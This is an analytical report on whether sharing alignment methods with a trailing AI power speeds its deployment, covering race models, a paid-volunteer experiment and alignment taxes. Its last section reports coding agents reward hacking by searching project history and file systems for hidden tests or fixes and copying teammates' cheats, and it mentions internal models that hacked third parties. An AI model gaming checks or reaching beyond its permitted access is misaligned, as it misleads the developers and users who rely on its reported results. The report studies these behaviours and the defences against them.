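# Do unsolved alignment problems hold back a trailing AI power?

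## The question and what would count as an answer

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it runs unsupervised. Researchers do not yet know how to do this reliably for the most capable systems. The United States and China are rivals in building the most advanced systems, and the United States is ahead. This report calls the country or company in front the leader and the one behind it the laggard. Whenever the leader's researchers find a better alignment method, the leader has to decide whether to share it with the laggard.

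Sharing alignment methods could make the laggard's systems less dangerous, which is in the leader's interest because an AI accident could affect other countries. It could also let the laggard use its systems sooner, though how much sooner depends on what is holding it back. A better alignment method won't relieve a shortage of chips, but it might be all the laggard still needs if it has a finished system that it considers too dangerous to use.

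### The worry about seatbelts and brakes

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, compares AI safety technology to "seatbelts and brakes" and warns that sharing it could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously", because people are more willing to use a system in sensitive civilian and military work if they can control it. RAND sees three ways in which this could leave the United States worse off. China could become a stronger competitor. Its armed forces could adopt AI that is slightly safer but still unreliable, and accidentally cause a crisis. A catastrophic accident inside China could also spill over its borders. American officials once had a similar fear about giving Pakistan better locks for its nuclear weapons.

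This question is separate from the worry that safety research leaks capability. RAND points out that interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings, has inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. Such designs are especially useful to developers who are short of chips, and they would speed up a laggard even if it had no interest in alignment. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, mention that safety work can improve a model's performance as a side effect, and that developers can also repurpose it to raise a system's "suitability for deployment". Only the second effect depends on the laggard holding something back.

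The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) gives nearly the opposite of RAND's advice. It recommends that both countries publish their latest alignment and control research, and argues that the United States might gain from publishing even if China did not reciprocate, because Chinese developers could build the methods into the models they release worldwide. On this view, better alignment gives no lasting competitive advantage. That is persuasive if the trailing power would have deployed about as much AI anyway, but much less so if unsolved alignment problems would have held it back.

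RAND itself raises the objection to secrecy that China's researchers will probably find most of the same methods eventually. It replies that even a lead of some months could matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up. So the dispute is over a lead of months and whether that lead depends on alignment.

### Two kinds of laggard

Suppose the trailing power would deploy its systems even with alignment problems unsolved, either because it doesn't believe in the danger or because it thinks falling further behind is worse. Sharing an alignment method would then make those systems safer but do little to speed up the trailing power.

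Now suppose deployment is gated, meaning it waits until somebody has solved a safety problem or judged it tolerable. In that case, the shared method shortens the wait. The leaders have briefly gated their own work. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked third parties. According to the Center for American Progress, both companies paused training on their new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their internal safeguards.

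Alignment problems can hold back deployment because AI systems fail or because people fear they will, and help from the leader affects these two cases differently. If an AI agent keeps deleting customers' files in trials, it will come into use only if the help includes a method that works. If a general merely suspects that an agent might misbehave, a convincing test result could be enough, even if the agent is no safer. That outcome is the worst for the leader, because the laggard then deploys more systems and each is as dangerous as before. The leader can also increase fear by sharing a frank account of its own accidents, which may give a complacent laggard a reason to wait.

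One country can contain both kinds of laggard. A start-up may publish a model within days of finishing it while a ministry refuses to give any model access to its records.

### Four problems under one name

Alignment concerns what a system tries to do, while misuse safeguards limit what people can get it to do. A model that writes malware at a criminal's request is doing what its user asked, but it has a safeguard problem. Political content control makes a model's output comply with state rules on speech. Ordinary reliability is whether the system is competent at the job. A medical model that gives the wrong dose because it never learned the right one is unreliable. If it did learn the right dose but gives a wrong one because its graders used to reward that answer, it is misaligned, and only this second kind of failure is evidence about alignment.

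Evidence about one of these problems is easily mistaken for evidence about another. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a Chinese open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download, run and alter. Its chapters on "agent security" and "safeguards" report mixed results. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks, which hide an attacker's instructions in an email, a document or a calendar entry, succeeded against the model. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. These tests cover attackers and malicious users, and they don't measure whether GLM-5.2 pursues aims of its own when left alone. Z.ai published the model anyway, which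 suggests that weak misuse safeguards did not stop the release, but it doesn't show whether a known alignment failure would have.

Language adds to the confusion because safety and security are generally the same word in Mandarin, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. When Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for better measures against "loss of control", the phrase included AI systems that their operators can no longer correct or stop, but it also had wider meanings. Chinese regulation also mixes different concerns. Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that the early rules aimed to keep AI from disrupting the state's existing controls on information, and that companion chatbots and AI agents came later. A Chinese firm that delays a model "for safety" may therefore be checking what the model says about the Communist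 Party.

The same tool can address different problems. RAND observes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings are used to train it, can teach a model to respect freedom and equality or to respect party ideology. So a shared alignment method could, in principle, remove a barrier unrelated to misalignment.

### From training to military use

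Deployment means putting a system to use, and different uses face different obstacles. The developer must first train the model, which takes large amounts of compute (the chips and data centres that AI runs on), but it can do this without trusting the model's behaviour. It can then use the model internally to write code or run experiments. Internal use needs no customers and often no regulator's approval, so whether it goes ahead depends on the developer's tolerance for accidents. A paid service needs enough chips to serve all its customers, and the state's permission where the law requires it.

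Open-weight release avoids much of that cost, because other people can supply the chips. Webster counts this among its attractions for Chinese start-ups, whose limited chip supply makes it hard to serve users and train the next model at the same time. But the developer cannot recall the model after release, and anyone who runs it can remove its safeguards. Military use has different obstacles, such as secrecy, enemies who try to deceive the system, and commanders who must answer for what it does. A misaligned system could also do some of the worst damage in military use. We could therefore infer little about military use from a finding that alignment problems don't delay open-weight releases.

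### Testing whether alignment is the obstacle

The obstacle that matters for sharing is the binding constraint, the one whose removal would lead the trailing power to deploy sooner or more widely.

A hypothetical trailing power can launch an AI system only once it has the compute ready and accepts that the system is aligned well enough. If the compute is ready in month C, and the power would accept the system's alignment through its own efforts in month S, it launches in month max(C, S). If alignment were solved immediately, it would launch in month C. This would bring the launch forward by S − C months if S is later than C, and otherwise the launch date would not change.

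| Invented case | Compute ready | Alignment accepted | Launch now | Launch if alignment were solved | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is far behind | month 8 | month 14 | month 14 | month 8 | 6 |
| Alignment is slightly behind | month 12 | month 14 | month 14 | month 12 | 2 |
| Chips are behind | month 14 | month 8 | month 14 | month 14 | 0 |
| The laggard deploys regardless | month 8 | no wait | month 8 | month 8 | 0 |

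In the first case, fully solving a problem that would have taken fourteen months saves only six, because the launch must still wait until month 8 for the chips. Sharing a published method would save less, since such a method is rarely a full solution. If it moved acceptance from month 14 to month 11, the laggard would gain three months. Other approvals can also delay a launch. If the censors don't approve it until month 16, better alignment saves no time in any of these cases, unless the same methods also satisfy the censors.

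The example ignores the chips and engineers that alignment work itself uses. A ready-made method could free some of both and bring the compute date forward a little. This would help even a laggard that never waits, provided it was already using some of its chips or engineers for alignment.

We would have good evidence that alignment problems hold back a trailing power if it had a finished model and the chips to run it, but withheld the model, citing its misbehaviour. If it knew the model misbehaved and launched it anyway as soon as the chips arrived, that would be good evidence against the claim. Statements of concern are weaker evidence than either, because a developer can be sincerely worried and still release its model on schedule.

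### How much extra deployment is too much

Sharing may be worth doing even where it speeds up a laggard. Expected harm from accidents is roughly the amount of deployment times the danger of each deployment, so halving the danger reduces harm only if deployment less than doubles. If a method cuts the danger by a fraction r, harm falls as long as deployment grows by less than r/(1 − r). For a cut of a tenth, deployment must grow by less than about 11 percent. For a cut of nine tenths, it must stay below ten times its original level. If the laggard would deploy regardless, sharing adds little deployment, and almost any improvement reduces harm.

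Sheehan suggests that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. If "25 percent safer" means a quarter less danger per deployment, total danger falls unless deployment grows by at least a third. We can't tell from the 2 percent capability gain whether the trailing power will stay below that threshold, since a model can be barely more capable and far more widely used. Researchers call it risk compensation when people take more risk because an activity has become safer.

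The rule also works only if the new deployments are about as dangerous as the old ones, and RAND worries that they will be more dangerous. Suppose a laggard runs 100 customer-service systems, each with a danger of 1, for a total of 100. A shared method halves that to 50. The laggard now trusts its systems enough to add ten military ones, each with a danger of 10 even after the improvement. The total rises to 150, although the number of systems grew by only a tenth. This total also covers only accidents, not what a stronger rival might do on purpose with systems that work as intended, which some American officials consider the larger concern.

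### Who trails whom in late 2026

On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available American model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a public proprietary model first reached Kimi's score of 337 on a common index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached it 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so some American developers trail Moonshot. The comparison excludes private models.

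Other measures give a longer gap. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind, using some test questions that developers could not have seen. The choice of questions affects the result. *How far behind are open models?* found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Three to eight months seems a fair range for now, but new chip controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) may widen the gap again, to nine months, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

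These are gaps in what models can do, and a laggard may be further behind or closer in putting them to use. The gaps still help us judge how much a time saving matters, because two months is a lot when the whole lead may be three. A short gap also affects whether a laggard waits at all. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if advanced systems turn out to misbehave in dangerous ways, the Americans will probably find out first. A developer a few months behind can therefore reasonably keep going and watch what happens to the leader, at least as long as the leader doesn't hide its accidents.

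## Formal models and an experiment on competitors who fall behind

Whether a trailing power waits for safer technology depends partly on how much it would lose by coming second. Economists and political scientists have modeled that choice mathematically. Their models can show which conditions would make a trailing power wait, and how total risk would change if a safety improvement ended the wait, but they can't predict what China will do.

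The draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) comes closest to addressing the question about sharing. Stafford and his colleagues model two states racing to use a technology that gives the winner a decisive military or political advantage but can also cause a disaster for both.

### A race in which either side can wait

The race takes place in rounds. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and can see the other's level. In the relevant case, the leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. In every round, both decide at the same time whether to use the technology or wait. A state at level 2 that decides to use it also chooses between the most powerful version it can build and a weaker one that it understands better. The laggard at level 1 can build only the weaker version, which it does not yet understand well. If the round ends without a winner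 or a disaster, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level before the next round.

An attempt to use the technology can win the race, cause a disaster or fizzle. A state that uses the most powerful version it can build faces what Stafford and colleagues call the full implementation risk, which is the chance that the attempt causes a disaster. A level 2 state can instead use a weaker version, which carries a lower, partial implementation risk but fizzles more often. The state with the more powerful version tries first, and its rival gets a try only if that attempt fizzles. If both use equally powerful versions, a coin toss decides who goes first. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and wins without risk, so waiting can be worthwhile if the rival doesn't win in the meantime.

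The winner scores 0, and both states score −1 if there is a disaster. The penalty for losing the race is between 0 and 1 and is called enmity. At an enmity of 0.3, a state considers losing 30 percent as bad as a disaster.

In this model, a laggard that waits is the gated kind, and one that uses its version at once is the kind that deploys regardless. The same state can be either, depending on the model's parameter values.

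### How a small safety gain can raise total risk

In one example, Stafford and colleagues set enmity at 0.3 and partial implementation risk at 5 percent. The weaker version fizzles half the time and the more powerful one 5 percent of the time. After each round, each state has a 25 percent chance of moving up a level. They vary the full implementation risk to see how it affects the chance that the race ends in disaster.

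The states' behaviour changes at about 17 percent and again at about 20 percent. This table lists the paper's strategies for each range, and the last column follows from the paper's parameters.

| Full implementation risk | Leader | Laggard | If the laggard catches up | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | waits | waits | both use the weaker version | 3.7% |
| 18% | uses the weaker version | waits | both use the more powerful version | 9.4% |
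| 16% | uses the more powerful version | uses its only version | both use the more powerful version | 17.1% |
| 8% | uses the more powerful version | uses its only version | both use the more powerful version | 8.6% |

Suppose a new safety method cuts the full implementation risk from 18 to 16 percent. Before the change, the laggard waits while the leader tries the weaker version, which has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, a 45 percent chance of winning and a 50 percent chance of fizzling. After a fizzle, the leader may master the technology, which ends the danger, or the laggard may catch up, in which case both states rush to use the more powerful version, with about a 19 percent chance of disaster. The overall chance of disaster before the change is 9.4 percent.

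After the change, the laggard no longer waits, and the leader responds by using its most powerful version to get the first try. That attempt has a 16 percent chance of disaster and a 79 percent chance of winning. In the remaining 5 percent of cases the laggard tries, also with a 16 percent chance of disaster. The total risk of disaster is therefore 16.8 percent in the first round and 17.1 percent with later rounds included, almost double the risk before the change, even though the technology is a ninth safer.

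A large improvement can lower the total risk. Once both states always use the most powerful version they have, total risk is about 1.07 times the full implementation risk. If the full implementation risk starts at 18 percent, the method would have to cut it by more than half, to below about 8.8 percent, to bring the total under the original 9.4 percent. If it starts at 22 percent, no improvement is large enough, because both states were waiting and the total was only 3.7 percent. Even cutting the full implementation risk to 5 percent, the lowest value the example allows, would leave a total of about 5.3 percent.

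The example treats the method as new to both states. A leader that shares a method already has it, but this makes little difference. If the leader's risk is already 16 percent and the laggard's is still 18, the laggard waits and the total risk is 9.3 percent. Once the laggard receives the method, the total rises to 17.1 percent, as in the example.

The leader's first attempt accounts for 16 of the 17 points of added danger. The laggard deploys sooner, but its chance of winning the race drops from about 5 percent to about 2 percent because the leader now moves first with its best version. So the example supports the fear that sharing could increase accidents, but not the fear that it would let the laggard win.

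The increase in risk also depends on Stafford and colleagues' assumption that rivals always reach the safest stable outcome, though they acknowledge that real rivals may fail to coordinate on it. With the same numbers and a full implementation risk of 18 percent, each state holds back only if it expects the other to. A second stable outcome is therefore possible, in which each uses its most powerful version because it expects the other to do so. Total risk is then 19.3 percent, and cutting the full implementation risk to 16 percent lowers it, because there is no restraint for the safety gain to undo.

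### Why sharing with an enemy can be safer

At an enmity of 0.6, the laggard uses its version at once even at 18 percent, and the total risk is 19.3 percent. The small method that nearly doubled the total risk at low enmity now reduces it to 17.1 percent. Stafford and colleagues find that, in general, safety insights are more likely to lower total risk when enmity is high, and have to be more effective before they help when enmity is low.

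Sharing safety methods can be riskier with a friendly rival than with a hostile one, which is probably the opposite of what most people would guess. A hostile laggard is already taking the risk, so a better method doesn't change its decision. A milder rival may be holding back, and a slightly safer technology could be enough to change its mind. Hostility is still bad in itself. In this example, raising enmity from 0.3 to 0.6 at a full implementation risk of 18 percent doubles the chance of disaster, and the authors find no case in which more enmity reduces it.

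They conclude that scientists should sometimes wait to share safety research until it substantially reduces the danger of powerful weapons. For example, major militaries have held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes, and a partial advance in safety might persuade governments that these weapons are safe enough while substantial risks remain. They also suggest making a less powerful version of a weapon safer, so that states choose it over the more dangerous one. They say explicitly that they don't consider sharing always harmful.

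### When a laggard cuts corners

The other main result of Stafford and colleagues is that whether a laggard waits depends on enmity and on what they call low-tech performance, the chance that the weaker version does not fizzle. Under certain conditions (mainly a low partial risk and a moderate full risk), the product of the two determines whether the laggard waits.

If the product is no more than twice the partial implementation risk, both states wait until one masters the technology, and there is no disaster. If the product is somewhat higher, the laggard still waits while it is behind, but catching up makes the race more dangerous because both states then start using the weaker version. Above a further threshold, the laggard risks using a technology it barely understands. In that case the race becomes safer if it catches up, since it can use the same version with more knowledge and a lower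 risk.

In the model, a weak laggard waits because it would probably lose anyway, and a less hostile one waits because it can tolerate losing. A laggard is dangerous when it is both capable and hostile. Weakness seems an unlikely reason for Chinese developers to wait, since they are only months behind on public measures. But a gap in months doesn't measure capability as the model defines it, which is whether a trailing state could still win the contest with the technology it has today.

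The authors caution against reading the result as a general case for helping a hostile laggard catch up, and suggest that reducing enmity may be a better policy. In their model, a state that moves up a level gains more powerful technology as well as better safety, whereas sharing an alignment method is supposed to provide only the safety.

### What rivals know about each other

In that model both states know exactly where they stand. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examine what happens when they don't. In their model, neither state can wait. Each starts with some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and each unit of safety lowers its performance in the race by one unit. The winner then uses the technology, and the winner's level of safety is the probability that no disaster follows.

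How much a small lead helps depends on the race's decisiveness. In a race with low decisiveness, luck matters a lot and cutting corners gains little. In an extremely decisive race, whoever performs even slightly better is certain to win. If capabilities are also public in such a race, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.9 chooses full safety. A leader ahead by 0.45 chooses half that level and runs a 50 percent risk of disaster, and one ahead by only 0.09 runs a 90 percent risk. Close races are therefore more dangerous in this case, whereas Stafford and colleagues find that they can be safer when enmity is high.

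The two results differ because catching up has different effects in the two models. In the earlier model, it gives the laggard a safer way to use the same technology and a better chance of mastering it before anyone has to gamble. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, it only shrinks the leader's margin. Which is more realistic depends on whether a trailing developer that catches up also comes to understand its systems better. A developer that catches up by training on a stronger model's outputs might not.

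If each state knows only its own capability, weaker states take more risk, because they suspect that they are behind but can't tell by how much. Learning its rivals' capabilities can lead a laggard to take less risk if it is hopelessly far behind, or more if it is close. On balance, making capabilities public makes the race safer unless decisiveness is high. In the main illustration, it makes the race more dangerous once decisiveness exceeds about 6, on a scale where 0 means that performance has no effect on who wins.

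They illustrate this with four historical cases, one for each combination of large or small gap and public or private knowledge. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly revealed a narrow gap, which led the United States to speed up its satellite programme. These four chosen examples make the mechanism plausible but don't test it.

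When the leader publishes an alignment method, a laggard may also learn what kind of systems the leader already has and which problems it has solved. If the laggard concludes that the gap is small and the race is nearly decided, it may cut more corners, even if the method itself is useful.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's technology can cause the disaster. This is closer to AI, since a trailing developer keeps deploying after another has won. Both sides then invest less in safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution and is still exposed to the other's recklessness.

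They also explain how enmity can be low even between bitter rivals. Enmity depends on how much a state would lose if the other side got the technology first, and a slightly better fighter jet wouldn't change much. This suggests that in AI, enmity could be high for a weapon that decides a war and low for an office assistant. If so, a laggard is more likely to delay the assistant than the weapon, and a shared safety method is more likely to speed up the assistant.

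### Companies that never stop racing

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) replaces the two states with three identical AI companies. Each divides its compute among research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any company destroys the value of all three.

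In the main scenario, each company spends half of its compute on capability research and 5 percent on safety. The takeoff period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The 75 percent figure is an input that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparisons between scenarios are more informative than the absolute risk levels.

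If every company has to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the companies raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. A common rule that also limits how much capability research each company may do lowers it to 4.1 percent. Without the extra safety spending, a common rule still lowers it to 5.8 percent, so most of the benefit comes from going slower. The takeoff period would then last 69 months.

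This model probably exaggerates the companies' response, because they earn nothing in it from serving customers. A real company that took all its compute away from customers would lose its revenue, and probably its investors soon after.

A shared alignment method resembles another of Gan's experiments more closely. Here the companies spend no more on safety, but each month of safety research produces more knowledge. With a quarter more knowledge per month, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the companies kept the same pace. But they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. In the cases Gan tests, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

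We calculate from Gan's formula for arrival dates that making safety research 25% more productive shortens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 17, and making it 50% more productive shortens it to a little under 16. More productive safety research therefore speeds up the race but still makes it safer on balance.

Unlike in the low-enmity example, safety gains never raise the total risk in these results. The companies in Gan's main scenario are already racing hard, so a better safety method speeds them up somewhat, but there is no waiting company for it to bring into the race. This agrees with Stafford and colleagues' findings at high enmity. However, Gan's companies are all equally advanced, so the model can't show whether a company that had fallen behind would respond more strongly.

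### An experiment with paid volunteers

All of this assumes that the competitors calculate well. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online, paired them to play for money, and told each to act as a company in a technological race. In every round the players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

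Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2. Unsafe choices also earned slightly more in every round. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all of that player's earnings from the race. Other players weren't at risk, and a setback didn't hurt the opponent. The probability of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For someone who always chose Unsafe, it was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

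The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often in both cases, 56.4 percent of the time at 90 percent and 55.8 percent at 60. The researchers also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured by having each person pick one of six gambles, would influence how often they chose Unsafe, but found no significant effect.

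The 10 percent group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a modest but statistically significant increase over the other two groups. This is the closest these studies come to directly testing risk compensation. Between the 60 and 10 percent groups, the danger of always playing Unsafe fell by five sixths, while Unsafe play rose by only about a seventh. Unsafe play would have had to rise sixfold to cancel the safety gain, which was impossible here because people already chose it more than half the time. But the researchers collected the 10 percent group's data later, in a separate wave, and 69 percent of its members were South African, against 23 percent in the 60 percent group. Once the researchers controlled for such differences, the effect of the maximum risk was no longer significant.

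The finding in the title comes from an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han devised after their predictions had failed. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This effect is barely significant if the analysis accounts for the player's first-round choice (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the relationship reversed, and those who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler regression that estimates one average effect of position, players who were ahead were also slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but the effect was not significant. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is therefore weak.

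The rules may also have produced some of the effect. A player who was certain to lose could earn 1.4 units more per round by choosing Unsafe, at no risk, because setbacks affected only winners. An AI accident, by contrast, can harm a trailing country as well as a leading one.

The evidence that players copied each other is better. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, and this held in every version of the main analysis. The researchers warn that even this association may not be causal, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game.

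An experiment with volunteers playing for £2 can show that ordinary people with no special taste for risk will cut corners in a race, but not how strongly a state would react. A government has advisers, rival ministries and months to decide, and it would face the consequences of an accident for years. The volunteers also knew the exact risk of every choice and couldn't stop to wait for a better method. The experiment is better evidence on whether competitors imitate each other than on whether an alignment problem would hold one of them back.

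### The assumptions behind the results

Everyone in these models agrees on how dangerous the technology is, but a real laggard would act on its own estimate, which could be wrong. In the low-enmity example, where the risk is 18 percent, a laggard that put it at 5 percent would already be using the technology, so a better method would not bring its deployment forward. A laggard that put it at 40 percent would keep waiting after a small improvement.

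The model by Stafford and colleagues also leaves out compute. Their laggard can use any version it knows how to build, as soon as it is willing. If it had too few chips, the extra deployment would come later or on a smaller scale, so the example may overstate how quickly a safety gain leads to more use.

The modeled races also end with one winner or one disaster. That may be realistic for a weapon that decides a war, but most AI systems are used many times and fail in small ways, and a developer can learn from a minor accident before a serious one. Stafford and colleagues relax some of their other assumptions, and their main results still hold when there are more than two competitors, when an accident harms only the state that caused it, and when even the highest level of knowledge leaves some risk.

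The models fit alignment least well where they assume that safety requires a sacrifice. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state gives up performance for safety, and in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states get a safer system only by using a weaker one or waiting. But an alignment method might make a system both safer and better at its job. A laggard could then want the method even if it had never worried about a disaster, and might deploy more AI just because the product works.

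## How far alignment methods make AI systems more usable

Many alignment methods make products better, so a trailing power may want them even if unsolved alignment problems aren't holding it back. Other methods cost money without bringing in customers, and a trailing power that isn't worried about its systems has little reason to use them.

### What alignment costs a developer

Researchers call the extra burden of aligning a system an alignment tax. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, divided it into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

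A performance tax means that the aligned model does worse at some task than the unaligned one. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra compute the aligned model needs to catch up. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the compute, which is a tax of 100 percent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30 percent. (Leike gives 40, but that includes the first answer, which the unaligned model would have written too.)

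The development tax is what a developer spends on researchers, compute and people to rate answers in order to align a model. Leike guessed that InstructGPT, an early assistant that OpenAI built from its model GPT-3, cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3. Aligning a model ten times larger would have taken about the same effort, so this tax becomes a smaller share of development costs as models grow.

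The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align a newly trained model well enough to launch it. OpenAI needed about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, it could align a model in three because it reused code and data. A laggard that received that code and data might have saved six months, but only if it had its chips ready and would not have launched an unaligned model instead. Leike did not expect the tax to stay at three months. The methods depend on people judging a model's answers, and they stop working well once the model does work that people struggle to judge.

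A performance tax is hardest on a developer that is short of chips. A company with too few chips to serve all its customers will probably reject a method that adds 30 percent to the compute for every answer, even if the method itself is free.

The LessWrong forum's entry on the *alignment tax* describes a worst case in which nobody can align a system, so a developer must either deploy it unaligned or get no benefit from AI at all. The tax can also be negative, when alignment makes the system work better. The best-known example is the training method behind ChatGPT.

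### How people's ratings made models useful

A newly trained language model only predicts how a text continues. If someone asks it a question, it may reply with more questions, because many web pages contain lists of them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns this predictor into an assistant.

The developer first collects requests that users might send. People write good answers to some of them, and the developer trains the model to imitate these. The model then writes several answers to each request, and people pick the ones they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers the way people would. In the usual version, if one answer scores d points more than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^−d). This chance is 50 percent for equal scores, 73 percent for a lead of one point and 95 percent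 for a lead of three. In the reinforcement learning step, the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Finally, people evaluate the result, and the developer usually has to repeat some of the steps.

OpenAI compared a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model with the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On requests from OpenAI's own users, people on average preferred the small model's answers, even when GPT-3 was given worked examples to follow. The small model's advantage came from following users' requests, which is alignment in the sense used here, and can't have come from greater knowledge.

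Alignment training made the first InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on some tests of translation and question answering, though OpenAI mostly fixed this by mixing ordinary text back into the training. Leike warns that the preference result leaves out the effect of content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with strict safeguards against misuse that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Its less restricted competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more popular, though they differed in other ways too. OpenAI's safeguards may therefore have driven customers away, even though its alignment method attracted them.

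### Why cheating makes agents unreliable

Developers now train models as agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs and editing files. An automatic check usually decides whether the agent has succeeded, and the agent may learn to pass the check without doing the work. This is reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. It is a form of misalignment because the agent tries to pass the check rather than do what its developer wanted.

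A typical training task gives the agent a real software project with a known bug and rewards the agent when the project's tests pass. But the project's history may already contain the official fix, and an agent that copies it gets the same reward as one that works out the fix itself.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models new problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model looked for the answers anyway. Some searched the project's history for the fix, then the raw storage behind that history, and then the whole file system for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests. The models did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui believes they learned to do it in training environments where answers could leak, and so doesn't consider it a sign of intelligence.

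Cheating also spreads between agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not.

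Reward hacking makes agents less valuable even to customers who have never thought about AI catastrophes. People hand over a long task so that they don't have to follow every step, but if the agent may have faked the result, they have to check it, which can take nearly as long as doing the work themselves.

### What DeepSeek and other Chinese developers do about it

Reward hacking also hurts the developer, because it undermines training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, explains that reward hacking can raise a model's scores without making the model better at the task. Even a company that wants only a stronger model therefore has good reason to fight it.

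DeepSeek does this partly through the system in which its agents practise. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that gives each agent a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. One unit of the platform, with about 160 machines, runs some 3 million sandboxes a day. The engineers treat the agents as untrustworthy, so they keep the sandboxes on a separate network from the training servers and route all traffic between the two through a single gateway. They can also set network rules for each task, for example letting an agent download software from one public library but not another. When agents misbehave, the engineers analyse what happened and restrict the access that made it possible. DeepSeek's agents already learn to exploit loopholes during training instead of solving problems in the intended way, according to DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek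 paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026).

*IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on another model for command-line work, describes similar precautions. The developers clean up project histories before training, block the agent's attempts to fetch existing solutions, and discard any run in which it cheated. They write new blocking rules based on the cheats they catch.

Sealing the environment keeps models from being rewarded for cheating in training, but it may leave the tendency to cheat in place. Gui's models kept looking for answers that weren't there, and a customer's computer is rarely as well sealed as a training sandbox. When early versions of MiMo tended to cheat, Xiaomi's engineers also turned those cases into training examples and added them to an intermediate stage of the model's training. This is closer to alignment than sealing the environment, because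 it aims to change what the model does when it has the chance to cheat.

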